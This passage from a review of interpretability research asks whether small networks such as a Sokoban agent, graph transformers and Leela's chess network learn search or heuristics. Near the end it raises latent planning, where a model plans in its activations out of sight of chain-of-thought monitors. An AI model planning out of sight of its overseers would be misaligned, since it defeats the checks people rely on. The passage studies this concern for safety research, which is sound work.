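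For long paths, the network used the rule but also stored pieces of the path at spare token positions. When the researchers replaced the activations there with activations from other trees, the network's predictions barely changed if the goal was within five edges, but changed considerably if it was further away. They studied only inputs that listed the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards, though preliminary checks suggested that the network used similar methods for other orders.

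Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to plan under teacher forcing, which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to do on star graphs. One likely reason is that a path through a tree can pass several forks, so the network can't get every later step by copying the next edge. Forks near the goal also provide easy examples that need only one or two backward lookups, whereas the only choice in a star graph with fixed-length arms is a full arm's length from the goal. The comparison is only suggestive, because Brinkmann and colleagues also made their task easier by using different tokens for the two ends of an edge.

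### When a larger network helps

Whether extra size helps can depend on the structure of the data. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* trained four-layer transformers on labelled pairs of vertices from a single graph and tested them on held-out pairs.

Some of the graphs were grids whose edges all ran in the direction of increasing coordinates. In such a grid, a path leads from one vertex to another exactly when no coordinate gets smaller. There is a path from (1, 3) to (2, 5), for example, but not from (1, 3) to (2, 1). A network that learns each vertex's coordinates can determine whether a path exists by comparing them, without following any edges. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 vertices, wider networks did better on the held-out pairs, and accuracy approached 100%.

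Wider networks didn't do better on a graph of 100 vertices divided into ten separate chains. The researchers suggest that separate chains have no simple set of coordinates like the grid's. They are right that one coordinate isn't enough, but two are enough for any number of chains. For the chains A → B → C and D → E → F, the following coordinates work:

| Vertex | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
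| First coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second coordinate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both coordinates increase along each chain, but going from one chain to the other always lowers one coordinate. So the comparison that works on a grid also works here, and the networks must have had trouble learning the coordinates.

A shortage of informative examples is a better explanation, which the researchers also propose. Ten chains of 10 vertices contain only 450 connected pairs, while ten chains of 40 contain 7,800. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% when each had 5 vertices, 80% when each had 10 and close to 100% when each had 20 or more. Longer chains gave the network more evidence about where each vertex belonged, and making the network wider couldn't compensate for a lack of that evidence.

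### Features of a task that favour search or heuristics

These experiments point to four features of a task that affect which method a network learns.

Depth is how far ahead the examples require a network to look. If nearly all the examples can be solved by looking one or two steps ahead, as with the naive graphs, a simple rule gets most of them right. If many need more steps than the network can perform, training can strengthen a shortcut instead of search. A network is most likely to learn search when the examples are spread evenly over the depths it can handle.

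Guessing works less well as the number of branches grows. A network that picks an arm at random is right half the time with two arms but a tenth of the time with ten. More branches can also make the right method harder to learn. Frydenlund's networks tended to succeed less often as he added arms, although his hand-built solutions needed no extra layers. The direction of the branching matters too, because working back from the goal avoids the forks in a star or a tree but not in a graph where several edges lead into each vertex.

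Surface cues favour heuristics, and they are hard to remove. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the puzzles with some feature, where $p$ is more than half, have the answer "yes". To make the answers even, researchers have to throw away most of the "yes" puzzles, so to end up with a dataset of the same size they must generate

$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. In Zhang and colleagues' rules-first data, 90.8% of puzzles with 15 facts had the answer "yes", which means generating between five and six times as many. For puzzles that also had a particular average rule length, the figure was 97.5%, or 20 times as many. Adding a particular number of rules raised it to 99.1%, or about 56 times. Filtering out every combination of cues is therefore impractical. The balanced graphs avoid this cost because their generator breaks up the cues from the start, but it can only break up cues that the researchers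 thought of.

Varied training data favours search when it helps the network learn which parts of the input matter. Frydenlund's two million training examples almost never included the same graph with two different goals, so a network could memorise accidental links between vertices and answers. He added examples that repeated a graph but changed the goal. For a larger network in which every token could attend to every other, the share of successful runs on graphs with five arms rose from 18% to 100%. When tokens could attend only to earlier ones, the extra examples usually stopped the network from memorising the training set, but it still never learned to solve graphs with shuffled edges.

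## Small recurrent networks that plan

If any small network can search, it is most likely one that reuses its layers, because reuse lets it take many serial steps with few weights. Researchers have studied one such network in unusual detail, a model with about 1.3 million parameters that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A game with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so it can't always undo a bad push. For example, it can't move a box out of a corner.

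This can make short-sighted rules fail. Suppose two targets lie one behind the other at the end of a passage one square wide. A rule that sends each box to the nearest free target leaves the first box on the outer target. If the agent then pushes the second box into the passage, it can no longer solve the level, because the first box is in the way and neither can come back out. The agent should have pushed the first box to the inner target, but the only reason to do so is that the second box will need the outer one.

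Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. They used model-free reinforcement learning, meaning the network learned from rewards and had no built-in simulator for trying out moves. It received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

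The network has three convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, around every square of the grid. It runs all three layers three times before each move, giving nine layers of serial computation. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, so it can continue a calculation instead of starting again. Guez and colleagues call this design DRC(3,3), where the numbers stand for layers and repetitions.

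Guez and colleagues listed about 2.04 million parameters for the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and counted 1.29 million. After checking with Guez and colleagues, they attributed some of the published counts to typographical errors. About 0.8 million of the parameters are in the final part of the network, which only turns the contents of the grid into a move.

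The original network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It was trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues then made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running. These thinking steps gave the network more computation but no new information, and raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory wasn't laid out as a grid, didn't improve.

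Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps, with a slight drop beyond 16 steps. The thinking steps seem to prevent hasty pushes. On levels that the network could solve only with the six extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. In one level, it pushed a box into the route that another box needed to reach its target. With thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for both.

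We would expect this behaviour from search, but it could have another cause. A 3×3 kernel passes detailed information only one square at a time, so a network that only applied rules might also need several rounds before a distant wall affected its choice. The number of thinking steps a level needed also had little relation to the number of positions an A* search had to explore. Researchers had to look at what changed inside the network to find out what the extra time was for.

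### Reading and changing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Bush, Chung and colleagues did the same with another copy of the network at around the same time (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Their probes had only 160 parameters each and took one square's activations as input. Similar probes that received the level instead of the activations did much worse, so the probes weren't computing the plan themselves.

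Taufeeque and colleagues' probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The decoded plan grew longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level. Bush and colleagues saw the same improvement during five thinking steps, in which the network ran through its layers 15 more times.

To test whether the network used the plan, Bush and colleagues made two sets of 200 levels, one with a short and a long route for the agent and the other with a short and a long route for a box. They edited the activations so that the probe would read the longer route. In the first set, the agent took the longer route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they edited, compared with about 30% for edits of similar size in random directions. In the second set, the agent pushed the box along the longer route in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

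Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels, where editing a planned box move changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. Some edits called for pushes that would have trapped the box, and the network tended not to make them. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually went back to a better one.

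The probes also helped explain why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. This costs reward, so at first it looks like a flaw in training. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them in the first five steps. Several results suggest that the network had learned to walk in circles to gain computation:

- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
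- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they trained new networks with a lower penalty for standing still than for moving, the agents stood still more often, but the total time they spent on cycles and standing still hardly changed.
- On hard levels, the plan's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at comparable times without one. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them.

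### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the plan to individual weights. Each of the 96 channels in the network's memory is a grid with one number for every square. In 20 of them, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. Another ten do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

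Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 random path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

An example in a straight corridor shows how the network fills in these channels. The box is on square 1, the target is on square 6, and the agent is to the left of the box.

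```
agent  box                    target
  @     1    2    3    4    5    6
```

A simplified example uses only a channel for pushing boxes to the right, with values that are 0 or 1 and spread one square per round. The network starts by marking the box's square and the square just before the target. One kernel then extends the path forward from the box, and another extends it backward from the target.

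| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two ends meet after two rounds, and the plan is to push right five times. Working forward from the box alone would have taken four rounds. Square 6 stays at zero because the target adds a negative value that cancels the mark the forward kernel would otherwise put there.

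Now put a wall on square 4, and suppose the box could also go down from square 1 and reach the target by a longer route. The forward path reaches square 3 and can't continue. Walls have negative values in the path channels, and the kernel that normally extends paths backward from a target copies this negative value backward instead. If a negative value always overrides a positive one and spreads only along an existing path, the channel changes like this:

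| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path reaches the wall | + | + | + | − |
| 1 later | + | + | − | − |
| 2 later | + | − | − | − |
| 3 later | − | − | − | − |

The channels for different directions also suppress one another on each square, so the strongest usually wins. While "right" is strong on square 1, it suppresses "down". Once "right" turns negative, "down" can take over and the network extends the other route. The rule-following network in maze B had no mechanism for abandoning a dead end.

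The real network does this with graded values and many channels. Its kernels for turning corners are separate from and weaker than those for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when necessary. It also uses different channels for pushes in the next ten steps or so and for later pushes, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times.

The network backtracked on one 20×20 level. Working backward from the target, it reached a fork, went straight on, turned at a wall and then hit another wall. A negative value at that second wall spread back along the path, and the network found the right route from the other branch. Forcing the values at that wall to be positive made the plan go through the wall. The researchers also tried this kind of edit on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the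 weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism isn't peculiar to one training run. It may still depend on this architecture.

### How much of this is search

The network looks ahead, since it represents future pushes and changing those representations changes what it does. It also derives the pushes at least partly from a model of what actions do. The kernels store where a push moves a box, and the negative values rule out moves into walls. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the plan adapts when walls appear or disappear, which a network with memorised routes couldn't do. The targets affect the choice of path because part of each path starts from them, and their positions vary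 from level to level.

More computation extends the plan only up to a point. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final part of the network, which accepts only 10×10 grids, with probes that work on a grid of any size. The network then solved 64 of the 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, and 221 of the 486 that fitted within the original size. It also solved zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

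The later work on path channels explains this failure. Values faded as a path grew longer, because the weights were strong enough only for the distances seen in training. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25×25. So the network already had a method that worked on larger levels, and its failures there weren't evidence of a shortcut.

It is less clear how the network compares alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it did not search, because they had found no sign that it represented several plans at once or assigned a value to each. By 2025, however, they had seen two routes for one box form together and compete. When they removed the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active.

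The network normally favours short routes because they connect sooner, much as breadth-first search returns the first route to arrive, but it doesn't always choose the shorter one. In one test, researchers gave it two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each with two squares left to complete. It chose the longer route, which reached the target with a stronger value. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

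For a single box, this crudely meets the definition of search. The network extends possible routes, drops those that hit walls and keeps one that reaches a target. But the hard part of Sokoban is how the boxes affect each other, and the evidence for search is weaker there. Bush and colleagues show plans in which the network changes which box goes to which target, as it would if it had evaluated the first arrangement and rejected it, though they describe this evidence as qualitative. Taufeeque and colleagues, however, found a level where the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. They also can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

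The 2025 paper goes further and presents the network as a mesa-optimiser whose path channels act as a learned measure of value. Whether the network qualifies depends on how explicit a mesa-optimiser's objective has to be. The network represents the targets explicitly, but its preference for short routes comes from how quickly paths grow and isn't stored as a value in the path channels.

### Tiny recursive models

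Other small recurrent networks solve puzzles by revising a whole answer instead of choosing one move at a time. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples, yet it beat large language models of the time on hard Sudoku and maze puzzles. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. The smaller model generalised better and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. That was higher than most language models of the time, which had more than 10,000 times as many parameters.

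*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes how the model works. It keeps two sets of activations, $z_L$ and $z_H$, and updates both with the same network, $f$. If $x$ is the encoded puzzle, the updates are

$$z_L \leftarrow f(z_L,\; z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f(z_H,\; z_L).$$

The model repeats the first update several times, performs the second once, and then repeats the whole cycle. With $L$ repetitions of the first update in each of $H$ cycles, a two-layer network performs

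$$2H(L+1)$$

layers of serial computation. Three cycles with six repetitions each would give 42 layers without adding any weights.

The scores don't show what the model does with those steps. On a Sudoku, it might try a digit, work out what follows and reject it if it leads to a contradiction. Or it might guess a whole grid and adjust it until it stops changing, without comparing two possibilities. Researchers have started to investigate this. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) cites an analysis of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with "reasoning or guessing" in its title, and another that describes the Tiny Recursive Model's recursion as a search through an attractor landscape. An attractor is a state that repeated updates settle into, and a network can settle into one without searching in the sense used here. To show search, researchers would need evidence like that from Sokoban,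 such as competing partial answers in the activations, and edits to them that make the model abandon one answer for another.

### Which resource matters

The Sokoban results suggest that a network doesn't need many parameters to search. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a non-recurrent network with 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as DRC(3,3). It solved 59.4% of medium levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 76.6%.

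The larger network also had 27 convolutional layers, which gave it three times the serial computation that DRC(3,3) does for each move. But it had no memory, so it had to start planning again after every move. Probes found a plan in this network too, which formed over its early and middle layers and didn't improve from one move to the next. DRC(3,3) could keep working on the same plan across moves, and could walk in circles to get more time. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that memory made the difference, but the results on thinking time also suggest that it did.

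With fewer serial steps, the network still planned, but less far ahead. DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, also represented future pushes, walked in circles and did better with extra thinking time, but its plans were less accurate over long distances. It has about 0.3 million fewer parameters than DRC(3,3), which may account for some of the difference.

The number of different weights in a network still matters when the number of serial steps stays the same. Guez and colleagues compared three networks that each performed nine layers of computation per move. One repeated a single layer nine times, one had nine different layers, and the third was DRC(3,3). The network with a single repeated layer did worst. The network with nine different layers learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up about as good on ordinary levels. When both trained on medium levels, it did slightly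 better, solving 94% compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

This doesn't support the argument that a shortage of weights pushes a network towards search, though we can't tell from solve rates which of the three searched most. The evidence better supports the argument about serial steps, though the steps needn't all fit into one move. About a million parameters were enough for levels of this size, as long as the network could retain its unfinished plan and keep working on it.

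## Look-ahead and heuristics in one chess network

The Sokoban network can keep an unfinished plan in memory from one move to the next, but the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, has to choose each move in a single forward pass through 15 layers. The Leela network has more than eighty times as many parameters, and its developers trained it to win games, not to serve as a research model.

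*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reported that this network looks ahead in at least some positions. Researchers have since tested how far ahead it looks and whether it considers more than one line of play. They have also found thousands of positions where the network works out the winning move and then plays a different one.

### A network trained to copy a search

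The chess engine Leela combines a tree search with a policy network, which gives a probability for every legal move. Jenner and colleagues switched the tree search off, so any look-ahead they found had to happen inside the network.

The policy network is a transformer with one token for each of the board's 64 squares. Each token is represented by a vector of 768 numbers, every layer has 24 attention heads, and every square can attend to every other. The output stage scores a move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

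The training data came from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself with the help of tree search. For each position, the new network learned to predict how the search had divided its visits among the legal moves. The network plays well without search. A bot that used only a slightly smaller version of the policy network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

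### Puzzles that simple rules get wrong

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the first and third moves belong to the player and the second to the opponent. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. A rule that counts pieces would reject the first move because it gives away a knight, even though it leads to checkmate on the third move.

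They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a second network, with only 390,000 parameters, to remove the easy ones. They dropped a puzzle if this small network gave any of the player's moves in the winning line a probability above 10%. They also dropped it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, since a network that misses the solution may not represent it. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one definite third move to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

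The small network's heuristics fail on these puzzles, but Leela has almost 300 times as many parameters and could contain much more elaborate heuristics. Selecting puzzles this way makes look-ahead more likely but doesn't prove that the puzzles require it.

### Patching the squares of future moves

Because the output stage reads each move from its start and end squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They picked a change that lowered Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but hardly affected the small network. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and pasted in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time.

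They measured the damage in log odds,

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that Leela gives to the right move. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 at layer 10. That would take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers found the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands. This averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%. It is a demanding control, because it picks the most important of 61 squares separately for every puzzle.

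The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in late layers. The third move's square was important in the layers between, as expected if information about the future move travelled to the present one.

One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), seems to carry some of that information. In this head, the first move's landing square often attends strongly to the third move's. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such links between squares. When the researchers cut this one link, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Cutting all the other 4,095 links in the head had much less effect. In most puzzles, though, cutting the single link had a smaller effect, so the network must often depend on other routes too.

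Other heads link squares that a particular type of piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after the third move. To test this when the third move put a rook on h4, for example, they cut the links that carry information out of h4 in the rook heads. They kept the link to the rook's current square so that the network could still consider the move itself. On puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or with a random square, had little effect.

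The researchers also trained a probe to find where the third move lands. Given the first move's landing square, $t_1$, the probe scores every square $y$ on the board by

$$h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c,$$

where $h$ stands for a square's activations and training sets $U$, $V$ and $c$. The highest-scoring square is the probe's answer. An attention head uses a similar formula to determine how strongly one square attends to another, so if the probe works, the information is in a form that a head could use. After layer 12, the probe was right for 92% of test puzzles. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights managed 15%.

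The evidence is stronger in some puzzles than in others, which these averages don't show. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the selected puzzles where the reply lands on a different square, all the effects were weaker, and the single link in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together.

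In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said the effects were large but inconsistent, and that some puzzles showed none. He also said the probe hadn't given the researchers control over the network. Removing the direction it had found often spoiled Leela's play, but so did random changes, and the researchers had not shown that adding such a direction could make Leela choose a particular different move. In Sokoban, by contrast, researchers could write a new route into the agent's plan, and the agent would often follow it.

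### Calculation or long patterns

One critic accepted these measurements but thought that patterns could explain them. The network might have learned a huge number of patterns that each cover several moves. One might combine an exposed king, a pawn that has to capture, and a file that the capture opens for a rook. Such a pattern depends on the square where the rook will land, so patching that square would change the network's answer and a probe could identify the square, even if the network never worked out the sequence of moves.

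Patterns should generalize to unfamiliar positions less well than calculation, so the critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games. On roughly 1,900 problems with only one winning first move, the policy network chose that move slightly more than half the time.

Other results looked less like calculation. People and search programs find long checkmates harder than short ones, but Leela found the first move of the longer ones more often. Leela also outputs an estimate of its chance of winning. On checkmate problems, this estimate was around 40% when the policy had picked the right move and 30% when it hadn't, whereas a player who had seen the checkmate would be almost certain of winning.

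One of the look-ahead researchers replied that these problems are so hard that Leela often gets the first move right by luck, because the move looks natural for other reasons. Removing puzzles that a weak network could solve was meant to exclude such cases. The researcher also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns.

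The result on long checkmates is weak evidence, since composers probably choose more surprising first moves for short problems. The estimates of winning are stronger evidence, and they suggest that Leela usually chose the right move on these problems without detecting the checkmate. Still, the two sides disagreed more about terminology than about what Leela does. The critic acknowledged that the network might combine patterns with occasional look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues had claimed look-ahead only for certain positions.

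The attention heads that follow piece movements are the best evidence that the network does more than match patterns. They contain part of a model of what moves do, and the network seems to apply that model to a piece on a square the piece hasn't reached yet. Jenner and colleagues note that these heads probably also have simpler functions.

### Further ahead and along two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the square of the seventh move had a small effect, and the probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, so the limit seems to be near seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent.

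Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In type 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In type 123, all three squares differ. L12H12 was the most important head for type 112, but no single head mattered much for type 123. L12H12 was also more active when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17 was more active when it didn't. Leela therefore doesn't seem to have one mechanism that handles every kind of position.

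The square of a player's later move had the strongest effect when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move, and the weakest when the later move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. This pattern held for moves one to three and three to five, and less clearly for moves five to seven.

Cruz suggests that the network applies the same mechanism at different distances. Unrelated memorised patterns would be less likely to produce this consistency, but a network could also recognise one type of pattern at several points in a line. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

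A network can follow one line several moves deep without searching. Jenner told Filan that the 2024 experiments are consistent with two methods. Leela might identify a possible checkmate and then look for a first move that prepares it, which resembles backward chaining. Or it might evaluate several first moves by what could follow each one, and only this method requires comparing alternatives.

To look for a comparison between two lines of play, Cruz needed puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move also had to lead to a predictable reply and follow-up, and the two lines had to use different squares. Only about 600 of more than four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line,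 but hardly at all between the lines.

This shows that future moves on both lines can affect the choice, but not that the network compares the lines in a separate step. The move probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one option automatically makes the others more likely. Leela may score each first move independently and compare the scores only at the output stage. Whether that counts as search depends on how it computes the scores.

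Jenner described a further test to Filan that his team never published. In a few positions with two ways to begin a checkmate, interfering with one left Leela's estimate of winning high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. The network seemed to represent either route as sufficient. The researchers set up these positions by hand and didn't find a reliable way to collect many more, so it is unclear how common this is.

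### Solutions the network finds and drops

Cruz also noticed that L12H12 sometimes attended to the squares of a checkmate that Leela then failed to play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela often discards a solution it has already reached.

They used a logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at a given layer. To read Leela's policy after layer 9, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling that those layers apply, and passed the result to the normal output stage. They did this for every layer and entered the resulting policies in a tournament. The table gives the ratings for some layers, along with each policy's top moves in one puzzle, which Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then giving checkmate with a rook. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to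 last.

| Policy read after | Tournament rating | Knight sacrifice (wins) | Queen check (loses) | Rook to h6 at once (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 997 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| Layer 9 | 1055 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| Final layer | 2268 | 88% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The steady rise in the ratings suggests that the middle layers' policies aren't meaningless, even though the output stage was never trained on those layers. Until the last few layers, Leela's ranking of the moves has almost no relation to its final ranking, so the layers do more than sharpen an early set of preferences.

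The final layer gets this puzzle right, but in others an earlier layer ranks the winning move first and the final layer doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Because a middle layer might rank the right move first by chance, they also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line when given the correct first move.

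The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and the right first move is a check in 77%. In 68% of cases, Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one, which neither captures nor gives check. Almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those take only three moves, well within the range that Cruz measured.

### Look-ahead still works in these positions

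To test whether Leela drops these solutions because its look-ahead fails, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Leela still gave the right move some probability, so they could measure whether an intervention lowered that probability.

The third move's square was unusually important. Cutting the single link in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, as in the original study. In 62% of them, it had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links combined. The probe found the third move's square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Part of that gap may come from the puzzles, since probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten ones.

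It is harder to show that look-ahead produced the solutions Leela dropped. Sandmann and colleagues tested forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first after layer 13. When they cut the link in L12H12, the right move lost first place in 30% of these puzzles. In the other 70%, it stayed first, supported by other look-ahead routes, heuristics or both.

In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the final layer's attention step and was displaced only by that layer's feed-forward step (its MLP).

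### A preference for safe play

To find out what displaced the solutions, the researchers measured which qualities each layer favours in a move. They took the measures from Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose authors wrote explicit formulas for things such as king safety and threats. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes quality $c$, the layer's preference for that quality is

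$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\, \Delta c_m.$$

Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 20. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A layer that gave 90% to the first move would score 7.

Early and middle layers favoured threatening the opponent and attacking their king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this shift caused the forgetting, the researchers steered the network. They used positions from ordinary games to calculate which change in the activations would strengthen each preference, then pushed the activations in that direction or the opposite one.

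The best setting reduced Leela's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this setting raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than pushing in random directions produced. On the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

That last figure overstates the benefit, because Leela had got every puzzle in the set wrong, so steering couldn't make the results worse. On the general set, Leela solved 519 more puzzles with the same setting but lost 129 that it had solved before. With steering, it also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering must do more than recover solutions that Leela had already found. A general push towards aggressive moves would help on puzzles, where the answer is often a sacrifice. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the forgetting,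 but it doesn't show how the final layer applies that preference.

### Why training leaves the mistake in place

In the graph experiments, networks learned shortcuts because they had too little depth or because the training data rewarded a shortcut. Too little depth can't fully explain the forgotten puzzles, since Leela had reached the right move before its last layer. The training target doesn't explain them either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93% of the search's visits went to the right move, which came first in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the target would have been the right move.

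They probably never appeared. The proposed explanation is that safe play is usually right in the games Leela trained on, and the final layer applies the same preference for safe play in rare positions where it is wrong. This resembles a shortcut learned from the training distribution, but the network has also learned look-ahead, which the preference sometimes outweighs.

Removing the final layer would be a poor fix, because that layer adds about 600 points to Leela's tournament rating. The full engine can correct the mistake through tree search, but it has to search more than it would with the policy from layer 13. Four other Leela networks also lost correct solutions between an earlier layer and the final output, though the look-ahead and steering experiments used only one network.

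Leela's final move is therefore a poor guide to whether it looked ahead. Anyone judging by the moves alone would conclude that it can't find some three-move checkmates that it had found. Jenner told Filan his best guess was that look-ahead always runs to some extent, but that heuristics sometimes determine the move without it. In those positions, a researcher could disable the look-ahead, see Leela play the same correct move and wrongly conclude that there was none. Finding look-ahead isn't enough to predict the move either, because a learned preference can still override it in the last layer.

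## Whether larger models look further ahead

Leela's network seems to look about seven moves ahead in one forward pass, and some language models have hundreds of times as many parameters. If look-ahead grew in proportion to size, these models could carry out long plans made in their activations, without writing any of them in their chain of thought. Researchers call this latent planning. It matters for AI safety because developers hope to catch harmful plans by reading a model's chain of thought, where latent plans wouldn't appear.

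Researchers have compared models of different sizes on graph problems, where they can set exactly how far ahead a model has to look, and on ordinary text, where an early word sometimes has to fit a later one.

### Learning one depth at a time

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested models on star graphs like the seven-vertex one. The model has to name the first step immediately. A graph's depth is the number of edges in each arm, so the seven-vertex graph has a depth of three. They count this as three planning steps, although working backwards from the goal takes only two lookups. They left out graphs with a depth of two because a model can solve those by returning the goal's neighbour.

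They wanted to separate whether training finds a strategy that solves the problem (discovery) from how many steps of that strategy a model can then carry out in one forward pass (execution).

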